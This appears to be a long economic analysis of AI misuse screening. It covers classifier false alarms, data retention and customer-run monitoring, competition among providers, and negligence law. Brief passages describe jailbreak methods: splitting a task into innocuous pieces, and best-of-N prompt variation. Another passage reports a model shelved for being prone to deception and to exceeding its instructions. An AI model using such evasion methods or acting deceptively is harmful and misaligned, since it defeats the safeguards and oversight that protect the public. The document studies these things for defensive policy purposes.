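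Outside testers also had little success. Trajectory Labs tested Fable 5.1 for about 74 hours with more than 6,500 requests and didn't get a working exploit from it alone. The testers got four by splitting the work into pieces that looked harmless and having a weaker model supply the critical steps. A classifier that judges each conversation separately is unlikely to catch this, because each request has a low probability of being dangerous. The research company Gray Swan asked for information on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use subjects and got useful answers on only two, both dual-use.

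The trade-off is clearer in the results for Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper model. Its safeguards block legitimate defensive coding less often than Fable 5.1's, but they miss some forbidden requests to find vulnerabilities in compiled programs.

### Do customers leave?

There is little evidence on whether false alarms drive customers away. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports that Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes customers' requests to different AI models, said in September that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. A routing company earns money when customers use several models, and its customers may not be typical because they already wanted a choice. There appear to be no public usage figures that separate customers who left because of false alarms from those who left over price or quality.

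Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presents the new version as a response to customers' feedback on price, data retention and safeguards.

A false alarm may cost the provider much less than it costs the customer. If one false alarm in 10,000 causes a customer to leave, and a customer is worth $1,000 in future profit, each false alarm costs the provider 10 cents on average, compared with $2 for the person it interrupts. Counting only its own losses from false alarms would lead a provider to block too much. But the provider also bears only part of the harm from missed cases, which pushes it to block too little, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

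### Who pays for a blocked request?

The direct charge for a blocked request depends on how much output the model generated before the classifier stopped it. According to its 2025 documentation, Anthropic billed API customers for the output generated before a refusal. It may have changed this rule since introducing automatic fallback to another model, which also raises the question of which model's price applies.

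For a single question, the model charges are small compared with the cost of two minutes of an employee's time. Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and Opus 4.8 costs half as much. A 20,000-token prompt with a 600-token response therefore costs 23 cents on Fable and 11.5 cents on Opus. If a classifier stops Fable before it writes anything and Opus answers instead, a customer who pays only for Opus spends 11.5 cents, and the provider absorbs the cost of the failed attempt. A customer who also pays for Fable to read the prompt spends 31.5 cents.

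A fallback from Fable to Opus can be more expensive when an agent has built up a long context. The customer normally pays a reduced price for Fable to reread cached context, which comes to 5 cents for 200,000 tokens at the $0.25 per million that paddo gives for Fable 5.1. Opus, a weaker model, cannot use Fable's cache, so it has to process all 200,000 tokens from the beginning, which costs $1 at its normal price. Unless the provider waives the difference, the customer pays 20 times as much for that step.

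### Checking the user instead of the request

A classifier often cannot tell a vaccine researcher from someone who wants to make a weapon, because both may ask the same question. A verified-access programme checks who users are and relaxes the filters for those who pass. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life scientists access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. By September it had enrolled its first participants, all from US organisations. Franceschi-Bicchierai reports in *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* that Anthropic also has a Cyber Verification Program for security work, and that OpenAI has a similar one called Trusted Access for Cyber.

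These programmes can shift some of the cost of screening to the people who need the blocked capability. Applicants spend time proving who they are, and the provider could charge them for the review. Other customers keep the strict filter, which they rarely notice. If checking a laboratory costs $500 and its staff would otherwise face ten false alarms a day, each costing $2, the check recovers its cost in 25 working days. Checking a student who has one question about toxins would cost more than the false alarm it might prevent.

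Approval doesn't always solve the problem. paddo quotes a security worker who claims to be in Anthropic's cyber programme and still finds Fable unusable for writing rules to detect attacks. At the time, the programme did not yet include Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic recommended Opus 5 for work that Fable would not do. Researchers outside the United States could not join the life sciences programme, even if their work was harmless.

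Verification also has to be very good, because the programme attracts the people it is meant to exclude. If ten of a service's 100 million users are attackers, a random user has a one in ten million chance of being one. If a single attacker gets into a group of 10,000 verified users, the chance within that group is 1,000 times higher, and its members can use the most dangerous capabilities with the fewest filters. Someone could also steal a verified user's account.

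Anthropic offers enterprise customers a more limited alternative called Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1 to scan their code for vulnerabilities and suggest repairs. Customers get the results but can't give the model arbitrary instructions, so Anthropic can offer part of the restricted capability without vetting each person who benefits from it. This works for standard tasks such as scanning code, but a biologist designing a new experiment needs to ask questions that no existing product covers.

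## What does screening cost customers in privacy, and who pays?

A provider can score an exchange, act on the score and delete the text within seconds, so customers with zero data retention contracts still get ordinary runtime screening. Screening conflicts with zero retention when the provider wants to compare today's request with one from last week, because it needs some record of the earlier request.

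### What a single request doesn't reveal

In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through. If each variation has an independent 1% chance, at least one of 300 will succeed about 95% of the time. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* lists this, along with state espionage and data extortion campaigns, as an example of an attack that becomes visible only across many requests.

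Some attacks consist of requests that each look harmless. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, describes someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. A thief using a stolen API key also sends requests that look ordinary individually. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) mentions an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

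Weak evidence adds up quickly if the provider can link a user's requests. Suppose one user in 100,000 is planning an attack, and attackers are three times as likely as other users to ask a certain kind of question. One such question raises the probability to about three in 100,000, far too low to act on. Ten would raise it to about 37% if each were independent evidence. Real questions are not independent, since an honest penetration tester may ask all ten, but a classifier that keeps no record of earlier exchanges can use only the evidence in the current one.

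A provider could keep only the scores and delete the text. It would then have little to investigate when the scores looked suspicious, and it couldn't run a better classifier over old conversations.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic finished an internal report on data retention in March 2026 and announced a major project on it in May. The resulting rule took effect on 9 June, the day Fable 5 launched. It requires every platform that offers Fable, Mythos or any later model of similar ability to keep those models' prompts and responses for 30 days. Users of Anthropic's consumer plans saw no change because Anthropic already kept their conversations. Organisations with zero data retention had to give it up to use the new models.

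By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in controlled circumstances, such as when an automated system flags something, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it has been flagged or the law requires the company to keep it. Flagged content can be kept for up to two years, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

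These protections were not enough for many banks, law firms and health care companies. A company that lets another vendor store its data may have to notify its own customers, change its contracts and meet internal rules on storage and auditing. Other rules govern who may see privileged legal material, a bank's non-public information or drug safety reports, and an Anthropic reviewer would not normally qualify.

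Stored data can also be stolen or demanded by a court. In The New York Times' copyright suit, a court ordered OpenAI in 2025 to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including ones users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because it did not store their data.

*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted internal use of the models and that regulated companies could not adopt them because storing the data would violate privacy rules, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The claim about the regulation is too broad, since it permits storage for a lawful purpose under suitable safeguards, but a company's lawyers may reasonably decide that proving compliance is not worth the trouble. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles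 it keeps secret, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed the questions.

In its August risk report, Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be unpopular and pose "real risks to our business success", but called it essential for catching attacks that span several requests. On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which it said would look for such attacks while keeping zero data retention. Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September.

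Until the new system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention. This is hard to reconcile with its August statement that retention was essential. Anthropic may have judged that large, known companies posed little risk, but it had cited credentials stolen from such companies as a reason for keeping records.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

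Enterprise Frontier Safeguards keeps the classifiers that check individual exchanges and adds a second layer that looks for patterns. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how the company divided the work with its customers.

The records of prompts and responses go into the customer's own cloud storage, such as Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage. Once they are there, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy. The customer sets the access rules and can encrypt the records with its own key. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* explains how such keys work for data in Claude generally: the customer creates the key in its cloud provider's key service, and the provider's audit log records every operation Anthropic performs with it.

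Automated systems then scan a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. A suspicious pattern triggers an alert called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team can collect the alert from storage or feed it into its existing security alert software. The team then decides whether the activity was misuse, so Anthropic's staff do not have to review anything.

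Customers can separately choose to store their own data, hold their own encryption keys, and have the provider's review fully automated. Even a customer that chooses all three has to let software read its conversations, because the monitoring software must decrypt text to search it. Choosing all three keeps the text away from Anthropic's employees, but the customer still has to trust the software.

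The autumn rollout has at least partly happened. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 24 November that the system had entered public beta. Customers can use it through Anthropic's platform, including the version on Amazon Web Services, and through Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. On Bedrock and Google-managed services, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data stays in its environment. Microsoft Foundry is not yet supported. The 30-day rule still applies to organisations unless Anthropic has told them they are eligible for zero data retention on Fable.

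### OpenAI keeps the alert

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, except that when Private Safety Processing finds a risk, OpenAI receives a signal with the type of activity and its severity. OpenAI can use this signal to decide whether to act against the account. The customer gets the full alert and can investigate it in its own records. To appeal, the customer can choose to show OpenAI the conversations.

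Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's guide for buyers, dates the start of OpenAI's phased rollout to 22 September. According to the guide, the system saves an exchange if a classifier refers it or a sampling rule selects it. It encrypts the exchange and writes it to the customer's storage, where the customer must leave it for 30 days. OpenAI keeps only an index and a reference to its location. Saving only selected exchanges exposes less data than saving everything, but an earlier exchange that looked harmless may be missing when a later one raises suspicion.

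| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, all options on | Zero retention with Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the records are | With Anthropic or the cloud platform | Customer's cloud account | Customer's cloud account |
| What the provider's staff can see | Flagged conversations, through a logged process | No conversations | Category and severity of alerts |
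| Who investigates an alert | Anthropic | Customer | Customer, though OpenAI can act on the account |

Both companies' promises have exceptions. OpenAI still keeps images for manual review if they may show child sexual abuse, because the law requires it to report them. It also reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from specific customers on specific models, with written notice. OpenAI can impose what it calls Safety Retention when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, and its staff may then read conversations that its classifiers flag. Advance notice is fair to honest customers, but it could also alert people who are misusing the models.

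### What customers pay

Anthropic charges nothing for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and has not changed its API prices. Customers who store their own records pay their cloud provider for storage, for each read and write, and for moving data out of the cloud (egress).

Storing prompts and responses for monitoring is cheap compared with generating the responses. Suppose a bank makes a million requests a day, each with a 20,000-token prompt and a 600-token response. At four bytes per token, 30 days of records take up about 2.5 terabytes. The assumed prices are 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month for storage, half a cent per 1,000 writes and 9 cents per gigabyte for transferring data out of the bank's cloud. If a monitoring system outside that cloud reads each record once, the total is about $440 a month, including a small fee for reads. If it rereads the full 30 days of records every day, the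 transfer charges alone rise to about $6,700 a month. The same requests would cost $6.9 million a month at Fable 5's list price, so even the higher bill adds only about 0.1%.

If the bank gets 20 alerts a day and an analyst paid $60 an hour spends half an hour reviewing each, the review costs $18,000 a month, about 40 times the lower storage bill. A Safety Case contains no conversation text, so the analyst has to find the relevant records before judging them. Neither company appears to have published how many alerts a typical customer receives, and the cost would rise or fall in proportion to that number.

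Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* also points out that the customer now has to staff the alert queue. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, made a similar argument about OpenAI's system in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), saying that zero data retention shifts the work of investigating but doesn't remove it.

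Large banks seem content with the arrangement. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators class as globally systemically important, and Wells Fargo's security chief said the result was exactly what the bank had asked for. These companies already employ people to investigate security alerts. A 20-person software firm might get one alert a week and have nobody qualified to read it, so its cost per alert would be far higher. Small firms also probably had little influence on the design.

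### Can customers police themselves?

The customer may be better placed than Anthropic to review cases of stolen credentials. It is the victim, so it wants to stop the thief, and it can check whether an employee was working when their account was active at 3 a.m. The customer may also be the better reviewer when an AI agent breaks into its databases.

The customer has less reason to investigate when the harm falls on someone else. Suppose checking an alert costs $30 and one alert in 1,000 is real. If ignoring a real one would cost the customer $10,000 and outsiders $100,000, each check prevents an average of $110 in losses, but only $10 of that is the customer's. A customer that considered only its own losses would skim the alerts or ignore them. It might also prefer not to document that its employee or agent had attacked another company, since the record could be used against it in court.

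A customer's review of its own alerts offers no protection if the customer is the attacker. The classifiers on individual exchanges would still block the harmful requests they detected, and Anthropic's eligibility rules probably exclude most front companies. But an attacker who controlled both a legitimate company's API key and its security team could close the alerts without reading them.

Anthropic answers that companies have long monitored their own staff for insider threats and have people trained and cleared to handle the material. It agrees that human reviewers are useful for confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms, but many customers told it that the reviewers had to be their own employees. This answer works well for a bank worried about theft but is weaker when the harm would fall on outsiders. OpenAI's approach handles that case better because OpenAI receives its own signal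 and can suspend an account even if the customer does nothing. But the signal contains only a category and a severity, so OpenAI has to decide without seeing the conversation and may suspend an innocent customer or hesitate to suspend a guilty one.

Anthropic has not disclosed how far back its rolling window reaches, so outsiders can't tell how slowly an attacker would have to work to escape it. An attack spread across several customers may be even harder to detect, since each security team investigates only its own alerts.

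Anthropic also loses a way to improve its classifiers, because it does not train them on these customers' conversations, and it loses the ability to search old records after a mistake. When Anthropic found the gap in its screening of contractors, it could still search eleven months of their messages. If a similar gap opened for customers who delete their records after 30 days, it could search only the last month.

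## Does competition push providers to screen less or more?

A provider that dropped its weapons classifiers would save money immediately, and most of the people hurt in any resulting attack would have no connection with the company. Amodei called this problem a negative externality in January 2026. He wrote that screening cuts into Anthropic's margins, that some rivals don't do it, and that nothing requires the companies that do it to continue. He feared a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by dropping its classifiers whatever the others do, but all of them end up worse off if they all do it.

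### The dilemma in numbers

Suppose two providers, A and B, each spend $100 million a year on screening. If only one of them drops its classifiers, it blocks fewer requests and takes customers worth $200 million in annual profit from the other. Each unscreened service adds a one in ten chance per year of an attack that does $10 billion of harm, which averages $1 billion a year. Each company bears $75 million of that regardless of whose model the attacker used, because the public would turn against the whole industry. Outsiders bear the other $850 million.

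The table gives the yearly result in millions of dollars, compared with both companies screening.

| | B screens | B drops its classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| A screens | A 0, B 0, outsiders 0 | A −275, B +225, outsiders −850 |
| A drops its classifiers | A +225, B −275, outsiders −850 | A −50, B −50, outsiders −1,700 |

Each company is $225 million better off without its classifiers, whatever the other does. But if both drop them for that reason, each loses $50 million and outsiders lose $1.7 billion. A company gains by dropping its classifiers whenever the computing it saves and the customers it wins are worth more than its own share of the harm its model would do.

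Amodei's two descriptions, an externality and a prisoner's dilemma, are not equivalent. Suppose each company bore the $75 million only for attacks that used its own model. If both then dropped their classifiers, each would gain $25 million, and outsiders would bear all the net loss. This would be an externality but not a prisoner's dilemma, because the companies would have no selfish reason to agree to keep screening. Amodei thinks voluntary industry standards and outside testing may help, which is more plausible if an attack would hurt every company. He expects that government action may eventually be needed.

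The June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suggests that the costs can fall on one company. Techzine reported that the exploit behind the suspension allegedly also worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only Anthropic's models went off the market.

Companies also face this choice repeatedly and can watch each other. If B took a year to drop its own classifiers in response to A, A would gain $225 million in that year and then lose $50 million a year, so its gain would last more than four years. If B responded within a month, A would gain only about $19 million and would lose it in under five months. People try to jailbreak every major model as soon as it comes out, so they would quickly notice a missing classifier. They are less likely to notice a slightly higher threshold, so gradual weakening is a more realistic worry than outright removal.

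Amodei mentions that screening is also voluntary in the United States for companies that make DNA to order, which have no federal duty to check whether a customer is ordering part of a pathogen. In a test by MIT researchers, 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. The result fits his argument but doesn't show that price competition was the cause, since some suppliers may have screened the order and missed the sequence.

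### Computing saved or customers won?

Saving on computing gives providers little reason to drop classifiers if the overhead is 1%, or $100 million on a $10 billion inference bill. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $68 billion a year. If half of each extra dollar of revenue is profit, gaining 0.3% more revenue by blocking less would be worth about as much as eliminating the classifiers' entire computing cost.

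The computing power that classifiers use matters more when a provider is short of chips. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra was straining its capacity, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A provider turning customers away could use the chips that run its classifiers to serve some of them. At $68 billion of annual revenue, 1% of capacity would bring in up to $680 million a year.

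There is much less evidence about customers. Anthropic quickly reversed course on Fable 5's hidden downgrades (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which suggests that it takes complaints seriously, but people who complain don't necessarily leave. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue makes it unlikely that customers left en masse, though nobody outside the company can tell how much higher that revenue would have been with looser filters.

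Competitive pressure probably differs between classifiers. Few customers would switch providers over a weapons classifier that flags 0.05% of traffic. Broad filters on ordinary biology and coding interrupt many more people, and Anthropic loosened both within three months of Fable 5's launch. Competition gives providers a reason to make such filters more precise, which helps everyone, but raising the threshold reduces complaints just as much and is quicker.

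Competition should also favour monitoring over blocking, because monitoring doesn't interrupt customers. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a check in which Claude assesses the conversation just after each response. The system adds a short instruction, and Claude outputs whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm and how urgently a person should review it. On Fable 5, this check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

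Self-assessment is cheap because the model has already processed the conversation and can reuse its cached results. If an assessment takes 50 tokens, writing it costs a quarter of a cent at Fable 5's list price, about 1% of the price of a long exchange. But the model writes the assessment after the customer has the answer, so self-assessment can't replace a classifier that blocks instructions for a weapon.

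### Screening a provider would want anyway

Providers have a direct commercial reason to block distillation, since it lets rivals copy their models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That many exchanges would cost about $1.1 million at 6.7 cents each, the price of a long exchange with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The original developer may have spent billions of dollars on research and training, so even a partial copy at that price is a serious commercial threat.

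Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers notable cases, from cyberattacks to fraud, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model, and it was a case of distillation, a way of copying a model. Anthropic chose which cases to publish, so the report doesn't establish that distillation is the most common misuse of its best models.

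Protection against copying makes other screening cheaper. Once a provider has built the software to run probes on every exchange and link suspicious accounts, adding a weapons probe costs very little. The public also benefits if the provider stops a rival from building a copy that has no safeguards. Still, a classifier trained to recognise attempts to copy the model won't recognise a question about nerve agents, and a provider that cared only about revenue could screen for copying without screening for weapons.

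Restricting access to a new model has a similar commercial advantage. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations for defensive security work. Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No* (2026) points out that this also slowed copying by rivals.

Business customers give providers another reason to screen. Companies that run public chatbots already pay Amazon or Microsoft for content filters, mainly to avoid embarrassment. A retailer gains almost nothing from a classifier for biological weapons, because its customers rarely ask about pathogens and the retailer would bear little of the harm. The demand for filters therefore mostly concerns harms that providers already have the strongest commercial reasons to block.

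### Promises not to release

A company can try to escape the dilemma by committing to hold back any model whose safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic did this in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. If rivals made similar promises, none would have to fear losing customers to a competitor that launched without classifiers.

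Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February, a month after Amodei's warning. The new text, which PC Gamer quotes, drops the promise to pause unilaterally, on the grounds that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the change as permission to release a potentially unsafe model if someone else has done so first.

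This is Amodei's dilemma applied to Anthropic. The company's reasoning has some merit, since a cautious developer that falls far behind loses influence over the others. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will wait. Researchers at GovAI, an AI policy institute, worry in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They still prefer an honest policy to a promise that a company would break under pressure.

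Pressure to launch can also weaken safety checks even if a company's policy stays the same. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, warns that companies have such strong incentives to launch quickly that they could easily rush anything they must do before release. She suggests instead assessing each company's most capable models at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter. The assessments would then not have to be finished before a launch.

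### The November 2026 pause

Nine months after dropping its promise, Anthropic held back models anyway. In a 30 November essay quoted in Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Amodei wrote that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" and delayed some launches until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

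Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. It delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. News reports often treated these decisions as one. The training delay has an end date, which Anthropic may extend, but the pause on releases lasts until the classifiers are good enough. Amodei does not appear to have named the models or classifiers involved, or explained how Anthropic will decide that the classifiers meet its standard.

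Anthropic has not said how much the release pause costs. Its existing models remain on sale, so it loses only the extra revenue that new ones would have brought. If a new model would have raised revenue by 5%, a two-month delay would cost about $570 million in sales, or $280 million in profit at the 50% margin assumed earlier. That profit would pay for nearly three years of screening at $100 million a year. The loss would be smaller if customers postponed their purchases, and larger if they signed long contracts with a rival.

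On these numbers, a provider can save far more money by launching with mediocre classifiers than by switching off good ones. The pause is therefore better evidence that Anthropic is willing to lose money than its decision to keep paying for screening is.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees from building models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens earlier. At an assumed $600,000 each, 100 employees cost $60 million a year, and Anthropic also loses the work they would have done on new models.

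Nolan reports that the shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, which suggests that investors didn't see the delays as a serious threat to profits. Even at the $965 billion valuation Quiroz-Gutierrez gave in June, that rise would be worth about $68 billion, far more than any plausible cost of the pause. But the rise can't be credited to the pause, because the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and rumours of an encryption breakthrough at Anthropic had spread over the same weekend.

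Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues. He does not estimate the effect of the release pause, which can reduce misuse even if it doesn't slow research, because it keeps the public, including attackers, from using a model that already exists.

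### Did rivals follow?

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, hopes that competition can also raise standards through a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is affordable and others adopt it to attract staff, customers and favourable coverage. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this.

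At least one rival has recently matched Anthropic. In September, Amodei committed the company to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei has also asked for a waiver from US antitrust law so that companies can coordinate on pacing. An explicit agreement between competitors to hold back products might otherwise be illegal, even if its purpose was safety.

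The evidence on holding back models is harder to interpret because OpenAI acted before Anthropic announced its pause. In late September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, in words quoted by Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, it was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more likely to exceed its instructions. The cancellation therefore concerned the model's own behaviour, while Anthropic's pause concerned filters against misuse by customers.

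On the day of Amodei's November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down would put them at a competitive disadvantage. By 5 December, no other developer appeared to have announced that it would pause until its own misuse classifiers improved. But only five days had passed, and a company with adequate classifiers would not need to pause.

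In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay, David Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry can restrain itself at all. He argues that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned, and that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's share offering. The November pause partly answers Karpf, since Anthropic did give up some sales. But the company was at or near the front of the field, where a company loses least by waiting. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) also objects that trying to lead by example means racing to build more capable AI, which induces others to race as well. He finds that Anthropic sometimes makes a short-term sacrifice to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

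### What other developers run

Most large developers run some kind of screening, but some disclose much more about it than others. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have published technical accounts of classifiers that screen for content about weapons or cyberattacks. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, described filters for requests about biological and chemical weapons in its 2025 documentation for Grok 4. Mistral, the leading French developer, has sold access to its general moderation classifier since November 2024. In 2025, DeepSeek described using a keyword list to pick out suspicious conversations on its own service and a language model to review them. Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a family of free safety classifiers, the same year.

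METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) gives a rough comparison of public commitments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a policy on severe risks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published one. The twelve did not include Mistral or any leading Chinese developer.

| Developer | Runtime screening it has described | On METR's list | Models with downloadable weights |
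|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Weapons, cyberattacks, distillation and other misuse | Yes | None |
| OpenAI | Biology, cyberattacks, self-harm, agents' tool use | Yes | gpt-oss |
| Google | Probes on Gemini, with published research on cyberattacks | Yes | Gemma |
| Meta | Llama Guard, for general harmful content | Yes | Llama |
| xAI | Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Some older Grok models |
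| Mistral | General moderation | No | Many |
| DeepSeek | Keyword list, then review by a model | No | Its main models |
| Alibaba | Qwen3Guard, for general harmful content | No | Many Qwen models |

The table compares what companies have disclosed, and several of the descriptions are at least a year old. It doesn't show how well the classifiers work or whether they cover all of a company's traffic. For example, Anthropic's classifiers were missing from its contractors' platforms for eleven months, even though its policy was one of the most detailed in the industry.

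An outside ranking suggests the same pattern but has similar limits. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded eight developers in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. The other five, including xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, got a D or lower. The grades cover governance and long-term safety as well as present harms, so a low grade doesn't necessarily mean weak filters.

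So Amodei was right in January that screening is uneven. The companies that disclose the most screening also tend to have the most capable and expensive models, where the overhead is smallest and the potential harm is greatest. Companies weighing costs and risks would explain this pattern at least as well as a general collapse in standards would.

### When anyone can download the model

A developer can screen prompts and responses only while customers reach the model through the developer's computers. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough chips can run the model without the classifier, which is a separate program. They can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. The developer may require screening in the licence, but it can't see who is running the model or switch off their access.

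Before release, a developer can still, for example, remove dangerous material from the training data or keep its most capable models private. Cloud companies that host the model can add their own classifiers. But they all sell the same model and compete largely on price, so the dilemma is worse for them than for Anthropic. If a host spends 80% of its revenue on computing and keeps 10% as profit, classifiers that raise its computing costs by 5% would take 4% of its revenue, or 40% of its profit.

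An unscreened model also reduces the value of everyone else's screening, because a blocked attacker can use it instead. A classifier prevents only the additional harm an attacker could do with the screened model compared with the best unscreened alternative. Suppose a would-be attacker has a 1% chance of success without AI, 4% with an unscreened open model and 10% with the best commercial model. Blocking access to the commercial model lowers the chance by six percentage points, rather than the nine it would if the open model didn't exist. If the open model became as useful to the attacker as the commercial one, blocking would not lower the chance at all.

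The gap between open-weight and commercial models can be small. Quartz (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3, a downloadable model from Moonshot, approached the performance of leading American models at lower cost. If open-weight models trail by six months, a classifier on a commercial model protects the public from each new capability for about six months. Classifiers against distillation may lengthen that period by making it harder for open-weight developers to catch up.

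Screening would still have some value after that. The largest open models need several expensive chips to run, and the unskilled attackers who worry Amodei most may just use the best-known chatbot. Governments could also use the delay to improve vaccines and outbreak detection, although Amodei expects such measures to give only limited protection against a fast-spreading disease.

Kimi K3's release helped prompt an industry letter urging policymakers not to restrict open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta backed it, and Google and OpenAI signed within days. Anthropic declined to sign. Amodei said he had never advocated a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Both sides have commercial interests in the outcome. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Anthropic sells access to models that compete with free ones.

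## How do lawsuits, laws and insurers change the calculation?

If a provider had to pay for all the harm its models caused outsiders, its interest in screening would match the public's. Lawsuits and fines make the provider pay for part of that harm, and insurance can turn that cost into a yearly premium. The size of that part is hard to estimate because most American cases about chatbots are still at an early stage.

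### How much care does the law expect?

Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the injury. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand put the middle step into a formula. A barge had broken loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard, and Hand had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone on it. He reasoned that an owner who leaves out a precaution is at fault if:

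B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss if it happens. If the precaution would only make the accident less likely, P is the reduction in probability.

Suppose a provider spends $10 billion a year on inference and has a one in ten chance each year of contributing to an attack that does $10 billion of harm. If weapons classifiers halved that chance, they would prevent an expected $500 million of harm a year. At the 23.7% overhead of Anthropic's first system, they would cost $2.37 billion a year, so a provider could reasonably do without them. At 1% overhead, they would cost $100 million, and doing without them would be negligent. Cheaper screening therefore raises the standard a court can expect, even when the danger stays the same.

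B should also include what false alarms cost customers. The earlier estimate for a large service was $365 million a year, which brings the total burden to $465 million, just below the benefit. A provider defending itself in court would therefore have good reason to present testimony from biologists whose legitimate requests were blocked.

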